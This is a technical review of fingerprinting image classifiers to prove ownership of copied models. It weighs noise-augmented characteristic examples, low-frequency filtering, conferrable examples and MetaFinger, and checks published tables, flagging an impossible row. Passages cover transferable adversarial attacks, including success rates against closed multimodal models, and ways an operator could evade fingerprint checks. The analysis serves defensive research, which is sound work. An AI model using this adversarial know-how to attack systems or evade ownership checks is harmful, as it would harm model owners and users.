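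Random changes also tend to cancel. If 10,000 weights influence a logit equally, the logit shifts by the sum of their changes. Independent random noise within 0.001 has a standard deviation of about 0.00058 per weight, so the logit typically shifts by about 0.06. If every weight changed by 0.001 in the most harmful direction, the logit would shift by 10. Pruning is unlikely to cause a shift that large, but its changes aren't random either. It moves weights towards zero, and retraining then adjusts the remaining weights together to preserve the answers to training pictures. An image that tolerates nearly all random changes of a given size may therefore still fail under a systematic change of the same size.

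So the method has no guarantee for pruned copies, and whether it works is a matter for experiment.

### What each increase in δ costs

Wang and colleagues pruned VGG-16 with Han and colleagues' method, which removes scattered weights. They made five copies at each pruning ratio, with average accuracy losses between 0.26 and 0.97 percentage points. Their table lists the transferability to VGG-19 and the Uniqueness Score, which is robustness minus transferability, so adding the two gives the robustness. For example, the plain version at 40% pruning has a robustness of 47 + 13 = 60.

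The table below shows the share of fingerprint inputs, in per cent, on which each network returned the recorded label.

| Version | δ | Unrelated VGG-19 | 40% pruned | 50% pruned | 60% pruned | 70% pruned | 80% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 47 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 42 | 25 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 83 | 82 | 60 |
| Noise | 0.003 | 88 | 94 | 99 | 93 | 90 | 85 |
| Noise | 0.005 | 86 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 95 | 88 |
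| Noise | 0.007 | 95 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| Noise, averaged | 0.001 | 55 | 89 | 92 | 90 | 78 | 48 |
| Noise, averaged | 0.003 | 67 | 97 | 105 | 105 | 88 | 86 |
| Noise, averaged | 0.005 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise, averaged | 0.007 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two values of 105 are impossible. With a transferability of 67, the Uniqueness Score cannot exceed 33, but the published scores at 50% and 60% pruning are both 38. *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the workshop version of the work, has the same numbers. Either the transferability or some of the scores must be wrong, so the whole row is unreliable.

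A small amount of noise raises robustness more than transferability, but adding more does the opposite. At 40% pruning, noise with a δ of 0.001 raises robustness by 30 points and transferability by 13. Increasing δ to 0.007 adds only 9 more points of robustness, because little is left to gain, but another 35 points of transferability. At that setting, the unrelated VGG-19 matches on 95 of the 100 inputs and the pruned copies match on 97 to 99, so the fingerprint is almost useless for telling a copy from an unrelated network.

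Wang and colleagues say transferability rises because larger random changes force the examples to become more general. A pattern that has to work for many versions of VGG-16 must rely mostly on what they have in common, such as the look of a strawberry, rather than on the details of any one version. VGG-19 has learned those common features too.

An owner usually doesn't know how heavily a copier has pruned the network. With a δ of 0.001 and no averaging, the copy pruned at 40% scores 30 points higher than VGG-19, but the copy pruned at 80% scores the same as VGG-19, so no threshold can accept that copy and reject VGG-19. With averaging and a δ of 0.005, the gap is only 15 points, but it is the same at every pruning ratio because all the copies match on all 100 inputs. Any threshold from 0.86 to 1 would therefore classify the networks in this table correctly. Excluding the faulty row, no other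 setting separates VGG-19 from every pruned copy by more than 2 points.

That separation depends on 15 inputs and one unrelated network. Wang and colleagues reported only VGG-19 in this sweep because they expected networks less similar to VGG-16 to match less often. They did not test a second VGG-16 trained from a different random start, which might match more often.

They conclude that averaging significantly helps both robustness and transferability, but their results are mixed. With a δ of 0.001, averaging lowers transferability from 60 to 55, which could easily be chance with 100 inputs. The averaged fingerprint does better on copies pruned by 50% or 60% and worse on those pruned by 70% or 80%. With a δ of 0.005, it does better on every copy and is no more transferable. With a δ of 0.007, averaging raises transferability from 95 to 100 and barely improves robustness.

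The CIFAR-10 experiment is a stronger test of transferability because the twenty unrelated networks share the base model's architecture. The values of δ are ten times as large as for VGG-16, which is consistent with a suitable δ depending on the network. The pruned copies lost 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 points of accuracy.

| Version | δ | Average of twenty unrelated networks | 80% pruned | 90% pruned | 95% pruned |
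|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 68 | 85 | 73 | 38 |
| Noise | 0.01 | 74 | 100 | 92 | 69 |
| Noise | 0.03 | 78 | 100 | 94 | 80 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Noise | 0.07 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

At 80% pruning, a δ of 0.01 already brings robustness to 100%, and more noise only produces more false matches. At 95% pruning, more noise keeps raising the match rate of the pruned copies, but the rate for unrelated networks stays at most 3 points behind. The unrelated column is an average, so some of those twenty networks must have matched at least as often as the average. To reduce false matches, Wang and colleagues add a high-pass filter, which the next section covers.

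### The same noise helps attackers

Researchers studying attacks independently found that adding noise to a network's weights makes inputs crafted on it more likely to work on other networks. An attacker without access to a target network makes adversarial examples on a substitute and hopes that they also fool the target. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) used a trained ResNet-50 as the substitute and 2,000 ImageNet pictures that all eight target networks classified correctly. In a preliminary experiment, adding random noise to the substitute's weights raised the share of examples that fooled a separately trained ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 60.6%, and the share that fooled VGG-19 from 16.6% to 22.7%. The share also rose for the other six targets, but only from 5.3% to 6.6% for Inception v3, which has a quite different design.

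Gubri and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, but a fingerprint match requires one particular label, so these percentages are not fingerprint matching rates. The experiment still provides independent support for the mechanism, because it used other networks and natural pictures and did not involve fingerprints. In a control, adding random directions to the input gradients themselves did not improve transfer, so the benefit came from varying the weights.

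They explain this by the shape of the loss around an input, treating another network's loss as a shifted version of the substitute's. An image in a narrow region where the attack succeeds may fall outside that region after the shift, while an image in a wide region probably stays inside. Pruning also shifts the loss, so a fingerprint maker wants a wide region. But a wider region also protects against the shift between networks, so the fingerprint can match unrelated models. If pruning shifts the loss less than a change of network does, a moderate width could cover the first shift and not the second. The small values of δ in the sweep seem to come closest to this.

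Gubri and colleagues also found that only a narrow range of noise sizes improved transfer. In the VGG-16 sweep, transferability was still high at the largest δ, so the two experiments may have covered different parts of the range. Too much noise would presumably ruin the network that provides the gradients for the search.

### Random noise against worst-case noise

The same group developed these inputs for a related purpose in a companion work. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Examples*, consider a client who hands a trained network to an engineering firm, which compresses it to fit a device. The client then wants to check through the device's outputs that the network still works. They use three algorithms. The first is essentially the plain characteristic example and the second adds random noise to the weights, with averaging over ten draws as an option. The third replaces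 random noise with the most harmful noise it can find:

minimise over x the maximum over Δ of Loss(weights + Δ, x, label),

where every entry of Δ lies between −δ and δ. The search alternates between two stages. With the image fixed, it changes Δ by signed steps that raise the loss, and pulls any entry that leaves the permitted range back to its edge. With Δ fixed, it changes the image by signed steps that lower the loss. The loss goes up and down as the stages alternate, but falls overall.

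Random changes cancel out, a weakness of random noise that this min-max version fixes in principle. If the image kept its label under the worst Δ, it would keep it under every change within the range, including any pruning that moved no weight by more than δ. But the search for the worst Δ is short and may stop at one that is bad but not the worst. Heavy pruning also changes some weights by more than δ.

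In *Intrinsic Examples*, Wang and colleagues made 200 inputs per network, using 200 steps for each and a δ of 0.05. The search had trouble converging at higher values of δ. Each pixel value could move at most about half the full range from its random start. The base model for CIFAR-10 was a six-layer network with an accuracy of 80.5%. Wang and colleagues pruned the whole network in several ways. Column pruning removes the weights at the same positions in every filter of a layer. Pattern pruning keeps a fixed number of weights in each small block of a filter, such as four out of nine, and removes some blocks entirely. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits, here by rounding them to a given number of decimal places.

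| Change to the base model | Change in accuracy (points) | Plain (%) | Random noise (%) | Worst-case noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of weights removed, scattered | −0.2 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 90%, scattered | −0.2 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| 95%, scattered | −0.8 | 64 | 100 | 83 |
| 97%, scattered | −2.0 | 36 | 73 | 54 |
| 50%, by column | +3.0 | 67 | 90 | 77 |
| 60%, by column | +2.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 69 |
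| 70%, by column | 0 | 38 | 50.5 | 41.2 |
| 80%, by column | −4.3 | 19 | 24.5 | 23 |
| 90%, by pattern | +3.0 | 83 | 100 | 78.3 |
| 99%, by pattern | +2.9 | 80 | 99 | 60 |
| Rounding to two decimals | −0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rounding to one decimal | −3.4 | 92 | 100 | 98 |

Random noise beats worst-case noise in every row where they differ, and under pattern pruning worst-case noise does even worse than no noise. Pruning spread over a whole network may resemble random changes more than a deliberate attack on one image, in which case preparing for such an attack does not help. The result reverses when pruning affects a single layer. When scattered pruning removed 95% of the weights in one layer, the worst-case version matched on 100% of its inputs, the plain version on 96% and the random-noise version on 87.5%.

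Column pruning does the most damage to the fingerprint. A copy that had lost 70% of its weights this way was exactly as accurate as the base model, yet only about half of the random-noise inputs survived. Like filter pruning, column pruning removes weights in whole groups, which independent noise on each weight simulates poorly. *Characteristic Examples* reports results only for the removal of scattered weights, so its figures probably overstate how robust the method is when a copier removes whole filters or columns.

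*Intrinsic Examples* describes the matching rate as highly correlated with accuracy, which would let a client use it to detect excessive compression. The correlation does not hold across kinds of pruning or across datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, 80% column pruning reduced the network's accuracy by 10.4 points, but the random-noise inputs still matched at 92%. On CIFAR-10, the copy pruned by 70% lost no accuracy but matched at only 50.5%. A client who relied on the matching rate would have rejected the good copy and accepted the damaged one. An owner trying to identify copies would benefit from the high matching rate on SVHN but would miss the CIFAR-10 copy.

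Starting from noise does seem to help compared with ordinary adversarial examples. In an appendix to *Intrinsic Examples*, Wang and colleagues report that after 80% of the CIFAR-10 network's weights were removed, ordinary adversarial examples matched on 83% of inputs, compared with 98% for the plain version. After 95% were removed, the rates were 52% and 64%. They also find that about 10 inputs usually give a reliable matching rate. That may be enough for a rough check of a device, but it is too few to support an accusation. If a network's true matching rate is 64%, the rate measured on 10 inputs has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 inputs.

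### VGG-16 and the missing unrelated models

For VGG-16, *Intrinsic Examples* uses only the first two algorithms, because worst-case noise needs too much computation and has trouble converging on a network of that size. After 30% and 60% of the weights were removed in a scattered pattern, the plain version had matching rates of 85% and 54.5%, and the random-noise version had 100% and 97.5%. Both versions held up better under pattern pruning of up to 87.5%, with matching rates of at least 91% for the plain version and 100% for the random-noise version. IPGuard's inputs are much closer to the decision boundary, yet all of them survived the removal of 30% of the weights on ImageNet. The networks and pruning procedures differ, but the comparison again suggests that distance from the boundary alone does little for survival.

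Rounding shows the limits of random noise more clearly. Rounding a weight to two decimal places changes it by at most 0.005, a tenth of the δ of 0.05 that the search allowed for. Yet on VGG-16 the matching rate fell to 89% for the random-noise version and 50% for the plain version. Rounding to one decimal place, which changes a weight by at most 0.05, lowered the rates to 80% and 34%, though the model's accuracy also fell by 7.3 points. One likely reason is that rounding isn't random. At two decimals it sets every weight smaller than 0.005 to zero, which amounts to pruning. Another possibility is that the search added noise to only some of the layers, which the method permits.

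*Intrinsic Examples* does not test the inputs on an unrelated model, either in its main text or in its appendices. The appendix uses "transferability" to mean transfer from the base model to its own pruned copies. Leaving out this test makes sense for the paper's stated purpose, since a client who supplied the network already knows where the device's network came from. But without it, none of these matching rates can support a claim of ownership, because ordinary photographs would also survive most pruning, and they match any accurate network.

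The random-noise inputs may have drifted in that direction. Wang and colleagues show images for the label "mushroom" from the first two algorithms. The plain ones are hard to recognise as anything, but mushrooms are clearly visible in those made with a δ of 0.05. In the VGG-16 sweep in *Characteristic Examples*, VGG-19 already matched on 95% of the inputs at a δ of 0.007, and on all of them with averaging.

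## Removing low image frequencies to stop false matches

Adding noise to the base model's weights helps a fingerprint survive pruning, but it also makes unrelated networks match more often. To reduce false matches, Wang and colleagues remove the broadest patterns of light and dark from the fingerprint images during the search. They call the resulting images low-transferability robust characteristic examples (LTRC-examples). With a small amount of weight noise, this cut the matching rate of VGG-19, an unrelated network, from 60% to 24% and reduced robustness only slightly. Their reason for removing the broad patterns is less well supported than the result.

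### Splitting an image into waves

The filter relies on the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites pixel values as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast. For a row of N pixel values x(0) to x(N − 1), the coefficient of wave u is

ω(u) = c(u) × [sum over n of x(n) · cos((2n + 1)uπ / 2N)],

where c(0) is √(1/N) and every other c(u) is √(2/N).

A row of four pixels that fades from bright to dark might have the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Its coefficients for waves 0 to 3 are 1.00, 0.63, 0 and −0.04. Wave 0 is flat and represents the average brightness. Wave 1 falls once from left to right, wave 2 falls and rises again, and wave 3 zigzags. Almost all the variation in this row is in wave 1. Setting that coefficient to zero and reversing the transform gives 0.49, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.51, which is a nearly even grey.

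The transform gives a picture one coefficient ω(i, j) for each pair of a vertical frequency i and a horizontal frequency j. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 coefficients per colour, as many as it has pixels, so the transform loses no information. Low frequencies hold the large shapes, and high frequencies hold edges and fine texture. Most of the content that defines a natural picture is in the low frequencies, which is why the JPEG image format uses the same transform (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018, *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*).

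### Do low frequencies transfer better?

Wang and colleagues measured how strongly their base model's loss responds to each frequency, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The response was strongest at the lowest frequencies. They infer that other networks rely on those frequencies too, so removing them should reduce false matches. They also cite two studies of adversarial examples, but these only partly support this inference.

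Guo and colleagues measured how many queries an attacker needs to fool a network, not how well an attack transfers between networks. Restricting one attack to low frequencies cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128.

The other study, *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019), did measure transfer. It restricted perturbations of ImageNet pictures to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. Low-frequency perturbations transferred better than unrestricted ones to defended networks, which are trained to resist adversarial examples. They had no advantage between ordinary networks, because such networks "share vulnerabilities beyond the low frequency subspace". They also didn't help attacks that had to produce one chosen label transfer to a different defended network. A fingerprint match also requires one particular label, and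 most networks in ownership disputes are presumably ordinary. *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability* (2024) likewise reports an advantage for low frequencies against defended networks but not against normally trained ones.

The effect also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Sharma and colleagues used one defended network to attack another, and their success rate fell from 38.1% to 20.0% as they kept fewer low frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that normally trained CIFAR-10 networks are most vulnerable at high frequencies, and ImageNet networks at low to middle ones. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes such differences to both the data and the model, and reports that CIFAR-10 networks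 are sensitive to both low and high frequencies.

The frequencies that matter also depend on the network's architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found that the harmful part of adversarial examples lies in middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks, and in low and middle ones for vision transformers. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, compared two ImageNet networks and found that high frequencies had 1.75 times as much gradient energy as low ones in a convolutional ResNet-50, but 0.88 times as much in a vision transformer. They treat low frequencies as common to all architectures and high ones as more specific to the source network, much as the fingerprint filter assumes. But their attack keeps the high frequencies because these also help it transfer to other networks.

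Results from other recent attacks are mixed on whether low or high frequencies help transfer more. The perturbations in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) transfer strongly and are concentrated at low frequencies, while *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) reports better transfer from amplifying high frequencies. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Yuan, Mao and colleagues damped the high frequencies of their gradients. This raised the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 39.0% to 44.5% and against Claude Opus 4.6 from 72.7% to 76.8%, but lowered it against Gemini 3 Flash from 53.1% to 50.8%. In *Frame the adversary* (September 2026), Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues still described it as unclear whether attacks should rely on particular frequencies.

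The filter could work even if low-frequency attacks have no general advantage. When an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph, the photograph keeps its large shapes. A characteristic example has no photograph underneath, so the filter removes large shapes from the entire image. ImageNet networks seem to rely on those shapes. When Maiya and colleagues dropped 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 35% on ImageNet but only about 2% on CIFAR-10.

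### The search, step by step

Each of the 500 rounds begins as it does without the filter: the owner adds noise to the weights, takes a signed gradient step and clips the pixel values. Three steps then follow:

1. Apply the cosine transform to each colour separately.
2. Set ω(i, j) to zero wherever i + j is between 1 and the cut-off k.
3. Reverse the transform to get an image again.

Filtering only the finished image might remove the patterns that produced its label. Filtering in every round makes the search rely on finer patterns from the start, and the base model still returns the recorded label for all 100 inputs. The filter acts on the image after the sign step, so the coefficients it targets are exactly zero at the end of each round. Filtering the gradient instead would not guarantee a filtered step, because taking the sign of a filtered gradient lets some low-frequency information leak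 into high frequencies, as Maiya and colleagues note.

The filter removes only a small share of an image's frequency coefficients. For k = 20 on a 224 by 224 image, Wang and colleagues estimate the number removed as half of 20², or 200 per colour, which is 0.4% of the total. The exact count is 230, with frequencies numbered from zero. The removed coefficients represent patterns that take at least 11 pixels to go from lightest to darkest. The filter keeps ω(0, 0), the average brightness. On a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, k = 2 removes five of 1,024 coefficients per colour: ω(0, 1), ω(1, 0), ω(0, 2), ω(1, 1) and ω(2, 0).

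Because the filter comes after clipping, it can push pixels out of the valid range. For example, removing wave 1 from a row with the values 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 0.57, −0.18, 0.18, 0.43, and no image file or screen can show a brightness of −0.18. Neither the paper nor its workshop version mentions a second clip or a check for out-of-range pixels. The published matching rates may therefore have been measured on inputs that an owner could not send unchanged to a real product.

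The error is probably small in practice. In an image of random pixels, removing the 230 coefficients typically changes each pixel by about 0.02, or five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Later rounds should remove less, because each step puts back only a little low-frequency content. An owner can clip the finished image once more, round it to the levels an image file can store, and discard it if the base model no longer returns the recorded label. The extra clip restores a little of the low-frequency content that the filter removed. In the four-pixel row, the filter reduces the coefficient of wave 1 from 0.65 to zero, and the clip raises it to 0.05.

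### What the filter and the noise each contribute

The table shows the percentage of inputs on which each network returned the label recorded from VGG-16. The filtered versions use k = 20.

| Version | δ | Unrelated VGG-19 | 40% pruned | 50% pruned | 60% pruned | 70% pruned | 80% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 47 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 42 | 25 |
| Noise only | 0.001 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 83 | 82 | 60 |
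| Filter only | 0 | 16 | 69 | 67 | 66 | 39 | 29 |
| Filter and noise | 0.001 | 24 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 82 | 56 |
| Filter and noise | 0.003 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Filter and noise | 0.005 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Filter and noise | 0.007 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The filter alone clearly reduces false matches, lowering transferability from 47% to 16%, a drop far too large to be chance with 100 inputs. Robustness rises from 60% to 69% at 40% pruning but falls from 42% to 39% at 70% pruning, and differences of this size could be chance. Even with the filter, the fingerprint is not robust to heavy pruning, since the copy pruned at 80% matches on only 29% of the inputs.

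Adding the noise to the filter with a δ of 0.001 provides that robustness. The matching rate of the most heavily pruned copy nearly doubles, from 29% to 56%, while VGG-19's rises from 16% to 24%. Any threshold from 0.25 to 0.56 would then classify every network in that row correctly. The gap between VGG-19 and the worst pruned copy is 32 points. Without the filter, the gap is 15 points at the best reliable setting and zero with the same noise.

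A larger δ undoes this. At 0.003, VGG-19 matches on 75% of the inputs, and at 0.007 it matches on 98%, two points below the pruned copies. The AUC is still 1 there because it depends only on the order of the matching rates. At 0.005, the filtered fingerprint transfers more than the unfiltered one, 96% against 86%. One likely reason is that unrelated networks also share fine patterns. If many altered versions of VGG-16 must classify an image as a strawberry, but the image cannot contain a large red shape, it may fill up with strawberry texture instead, which VGG-19 has also learned.

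### How much to remove

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four cut-offs. The next table gives their results for a δ of 0.001, in per cent, and the number of coefficients each cut-off removes per colour.

| k | Coefficients removed | Unrelated VGG-19 | 40% pruned | 50% pruned | 60% pruned | 70% pruned | 80% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 83 | 82 | 60 |
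| 5 | 20 | 26 | 79 | 78 | 88 | 71 | 40 |
| 10 | 65 | 31 | 81 | 80 | 80 | 69 | 55 |
| 20 | 230 | 24 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 82 | 56 |
| 30 | 495 | 28 | 82 | 91 | 80 | 80 | 63 |

They explain the pattern as a trade-off in which removing more low frequencies makes the fingerprint less transferable up to k = 20, but beyond that the loss of robustness outweighs the gain. The figures don't clearly support this. Transferability goes from 26% to 31%, 24% and 28% as k grows, which is consistent with no trend. At 80% pruning, k = 30 does better than k = 20 on both robustness and the Uniqueness Score (35 against 32).

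Setting k = 5 achieves nearly all of the reduction in false matches, although the filter then removes only 20 of the 50,176 coefficients per colour. Those 20 coefficients represent the broadest patterns in the image, which take at least 45 pixels to go from lightest to darkest. Removing 20 coefficients at random would presumably make little difference, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. With more noise, a higher cut-off may increase false matches. At δ = 0.003, VGG-19 matches on 68% of the inputs for k = 5, 67% for k = 10, 75% for k = 20 and 76% for k = 30.

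### CIFAR-10 and twenty networks of the same design

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues tested the filter against the same twenty twins of the base model. Results for selected settings are below, in per cent.

| k | δ | Average of twenty unrelated networks | 80% pruned | 90% pruned | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 68 | 85 | 73 | 38 |
| No filter | 0.03 | 78 | 100 | 94 | 80 |
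| 1 | 0 | 59 | 98 | 79 | 54 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 78 | 99 | 93 | 79 |
| 2 | 0 | 28 | 70 | 68 | 63 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 69 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 3 | 0 | 36 | 56 | 55 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 60 | 75 | 73 | 69 |

The best setting is k = 2 with a δ of 0.03. The pruned copies match on at least 94% of the inputs, but the twenty unrelated networks still match on an average of 51%, about five times the rate of blind guessing. The 43-point gap would be wide enough to tell them apart if all twenty networks were close to the average. Wang and colleagues don't report the highest of the twenty rates, which an owner would need to set a threshold.

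The choice of k matters much more here than on ImageNet. Without noise, going from k = 1 to k = 2 removes only three more coefficients per colour but lowers transferability from 59% to 28%. Going to k = 3 removes four more, but transferability rises to 36% and robustness falls at every pruning ratio. Removing more low frequencies therefore does not reliably reduce false matches. The size of the effect at k = 2 is surprising because the attack studies found that CIFAR-10 networks depend less on low frequencies than ImageNet networks do. The filter evidently works in this experiment, but the published explanation is incomplete.

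### What an owner has to assume

The method requires inputs with spatial frequencies. Wang and colleagues say their approach extends to other kinds of data, but they tested it only on images, and text has no obvious counterpart to low spatial frequencies. Both base models were convolutional, and the filter might behave quite differently on a vision transformer, which depends more on low frequencies.

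An owner also has to choose k and δ, and a poor choice makes the results much worse. Tripling δ from 0.001 to 0.003 raises transferability on ImageNet from 24% to 75%, and moving k one step too far on CIFAR-10 lowers robustness at 80% pruning by 25 points. Wang and colleagues give no rule for predicting good values from the base model alone. They chose their best settings using the same pruned copies and unrelated networks they report results for, so the scores for those settings are probably somewhat too favourable. A new owner would have to prune some copies and find or train some unrelated networks to tune the method, then test it on others.

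### Smoothing and recompressing the inputs

The operator of a suspect model can alter a picture before it reaches the network. Blurring the picture or saving it again as a JPEG weakens fine detail, which the fingerprint depends on because the filter has removed its broad patterns. Even an honest operator might do this, since many services recompress or resize uploads, and a camera pointed at a fingerprint image would blur it slightly.

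Experiments on adversarial attacks suggest that an operator could weaken high-frequency fingerprints by processing images before the network sees them. Guo and colleagues applied either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a reduction of each colour to eight levels to the inputs of a ResNet-50. An attack that searched all frequencies then made no progress, while one restricted to low frequencies still succeeded. Chen and colleagues removed high frequencies from CIFAR-10 adversarial examples that convolutional networks had always misclassified, and accuracy recovered to about 40% at the best filter width. Characteristic examples might hold up better, because the search that creates them pushes them much deeper into a label's region than most attacks go. Heavy blurring also makes the network less accurate on real pictures, though recompression at a moderate quality probably reduces accuracy much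 less.

Wang and colleagues did not test their filtered fingerprints on smoothed or recompressed inputs, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. *FBI* (2022), which proposes fingerprinting models with ordinary pictures, comes closest, but it tested other fingerprints. These included "sensitive examples", inputs designed to change label after any tampering with the model. On ImageNet, 20 of them failed to distinguish the original model from a version that compressed its inputs as JPEGs, so even a deliberately fragile fingerprint can survive recompression. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, disrupted IPGuard more because it distorts the decision boundaries near which IPGuard places its inputs.

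An operator could also try to detect the fingerprint images. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so an image with almost none there is easy to recognise, and the operator could return a random label for it. An owner could prepare for recompression by applying random blurring and JPEG compression during the search, just as adding weight noise prepares for pruning. But the resulting fingerprint images would have to rely on coarser patterns, which unrelated networks are more likely to share.

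## Using sample copies and sample strangers to choose the fingerprint

IPGuard and the characteristic examples need only the base model. An owner can instead train some sample copies and some sample strangers (unrelated models), then search for inputs on which the copies match the base model and the strangers don't. This addresses the conflict directly, because the search penalises false matches while it shapes each input. But it needs much more computation, and an input that separates 18 copies from 18 unrelated models may do worse on models outside that sample.

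### Conferrable examples

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, call an adversarial example conferrable if it carries over from the base model to its copies but not to unrelated models. They had a particular kind of copier in mind, one who sends pictures to the base model, records its labels and trains a new network on them. This is a form of distillation, and the copy inherits no weights. They score an input by

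conferrability = (share of copies that match) × (1 − share of unrelated models that match).

An input scores 1 if every copy matches it and no unrelated model does, and 0 if every network matches it or none does.

A gradient search needs a smooth version of this score. For each label, Lukas and colleagues average the probability that the copies give it, do the same for the unrelated models, and multiply the copies' average by one minus the other. A softmax over these products gives the output of a combined network, the ensemble. They then change a photograph in small steps to lower

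loss = H(1, highest ensemble output) − H(base model's original answer, its new answer) + H(base model's new answer, copies' average answer).

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities fits another. The ensemble term falls as some label becomes more conferrable. The subtracted term favors pictures that move the base model away from its original answer, and the last term keeps the copies in agreement with the base model. The three terms have equal weight. No pixel value may change by more than a set limit, and the owner records the label the base model gives the final picture.

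For CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 copies and 18 unrelated models, all with the same ResNet20 design as the base model. They trained both groups on the same training pictures, using the base model's labels for the copies and the true labels for the unrelated models. Neither group included a pruned network.

After the search, they keep only inputs that score at least 0.95 on the two pools. Each pool has 18 models, so one copy that fails to match or one false match limits the score to 17/18, or 0.944. An input therefore passes only if every copy matches and no unrelated model does.

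### Multiplying or subtracting

Wang and colleagues' Uniqueness Score subtracts one matching rate from the other instead of multiplying. The two scores can rank the same inputs differently, as these examples show.

| Input | Copies that match | Unrelated models that match | Product score | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% | 15% | 0.510 | 0.45 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.00 |
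| D | 98% | 75% | 0.245 | 0.23 |

B scores higher than A by the product but lower by the difference. The product also ranks C slightly above D, even though C is no more informative than a coin toss. The rates for D are the averages that Lukas and colleagues measured on new models at their largest pixel limit.

The product is the probability that a randomly chosen copy matches and a randomly chosen unrelated model doesn't. The difference is that probability minus the probability that the unrelated model matches and the copy doesn't. An ownership test counts matches over all inputs, so the gap in match rate between the average copy and the average unrelated model is the average of the differences, which makes the difference a better guide to how much an input helps. The choice between the two scores hardly affects the filter, because they are almost equal above 0.95. It matters more when an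 owner judges inputs on new models, where both match rates are usually far from ideal.

### What conferrable examples survive

The threshold for declaring a model derived has to be high because unrelated models also match on many inputs. Lukas and colleagues set it by experiment at 63% for a pixel limit of 0.01, 75% for 0.025, 84% for 0.05 and 87% for 0.1 or more. At a limit of 0.025, unrelated models matched on more than half of the inputs, compared with the 10% expected from blind guessing. This is partly because the search often turned cats into dogs or cars into trucks, and a network that misclassifies a cat is more likely to label it "dog" than anything else.

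The fingerprint survived pruning as long as the copy remained useful. Copies with 70% and 80% of their weights pruned were 88.0% and 87.0% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the base model, and their matching rates stayed above the threshold. At 90% pruning, accuracy fell to 83.4%. Lukas and colleagues considered a copy less than 85.55% accurate not worth stealing, so they counted this as a failed attack regardless of the matching rate. Four kinds of fine-tuning, two of which first reset the last layer to random weights, didn't remove the fingerprint either.

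Conferrable examples outperformed IPGuard most clearly on copies trained from scratch on the base model's labels. In a test on ten new networks with 100 inputs, conferrable examples reached an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. On IPGuard's inputs, the copies matched the base model's answers 17.6% of the time and unrelated models matched them 16.3% of the time, so the inputs barely distinguished the two groups. Cao and colleagues had claimed that IPGuard was robust only for copies that start from the base model's weights.

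Adversarial training defeated the method. Training a copy on adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures teaches it to resist the kind of input that makes up the fingerprint. Such copies matched the base model on only 15% of the inputs at a pixel limit of 0.025, far below honest rivals, and were 89.75% accurate, so the copier lost no accuracy. Transfer learning also removed the fingerprint when the copier started from a network already trained on small ImageNet pictures and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 pictures with the base model's labels. The fingerprint survived when the copier instead used pictures from CINIC, a similar collection. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network learned the CIFAR-10 task in too few updates to pick up the base model's peculiarities.

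### Cheaper pools and more natural pictures

Two later methods changed how an owner builds the pools and what the inputs look like. *MetaFinger* (Yang, Wang and Wang, 2022) trains a few unrelated models, then makes more by adding random noise to each one's weights and fine-tuning the result. It makes copies of the base model the same way. The search starts from training photographs and alters them to bring the copies' answers closer together and push the unrelated models' answers away from them. The method sets some models aside during the search and discards any picture that fails on one of those.

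With six unrelated models and five variants of each, the average matching rates of copies and unrelated models were 93 points apart. Using fifteen unrelated models without variants worked less well. Copies that had lost up to 70% of their weights and then been fine-tuned still matched on more than 95% of the inputs. Copies also matched more than 80% of the time when the operator blurred the pictures or added noise to them. The pools contained only ResNets. New ResNet, VGG and DenseNet models matched on 4% to 5% of the inputs, but an InceptionV3 matched on 12%.

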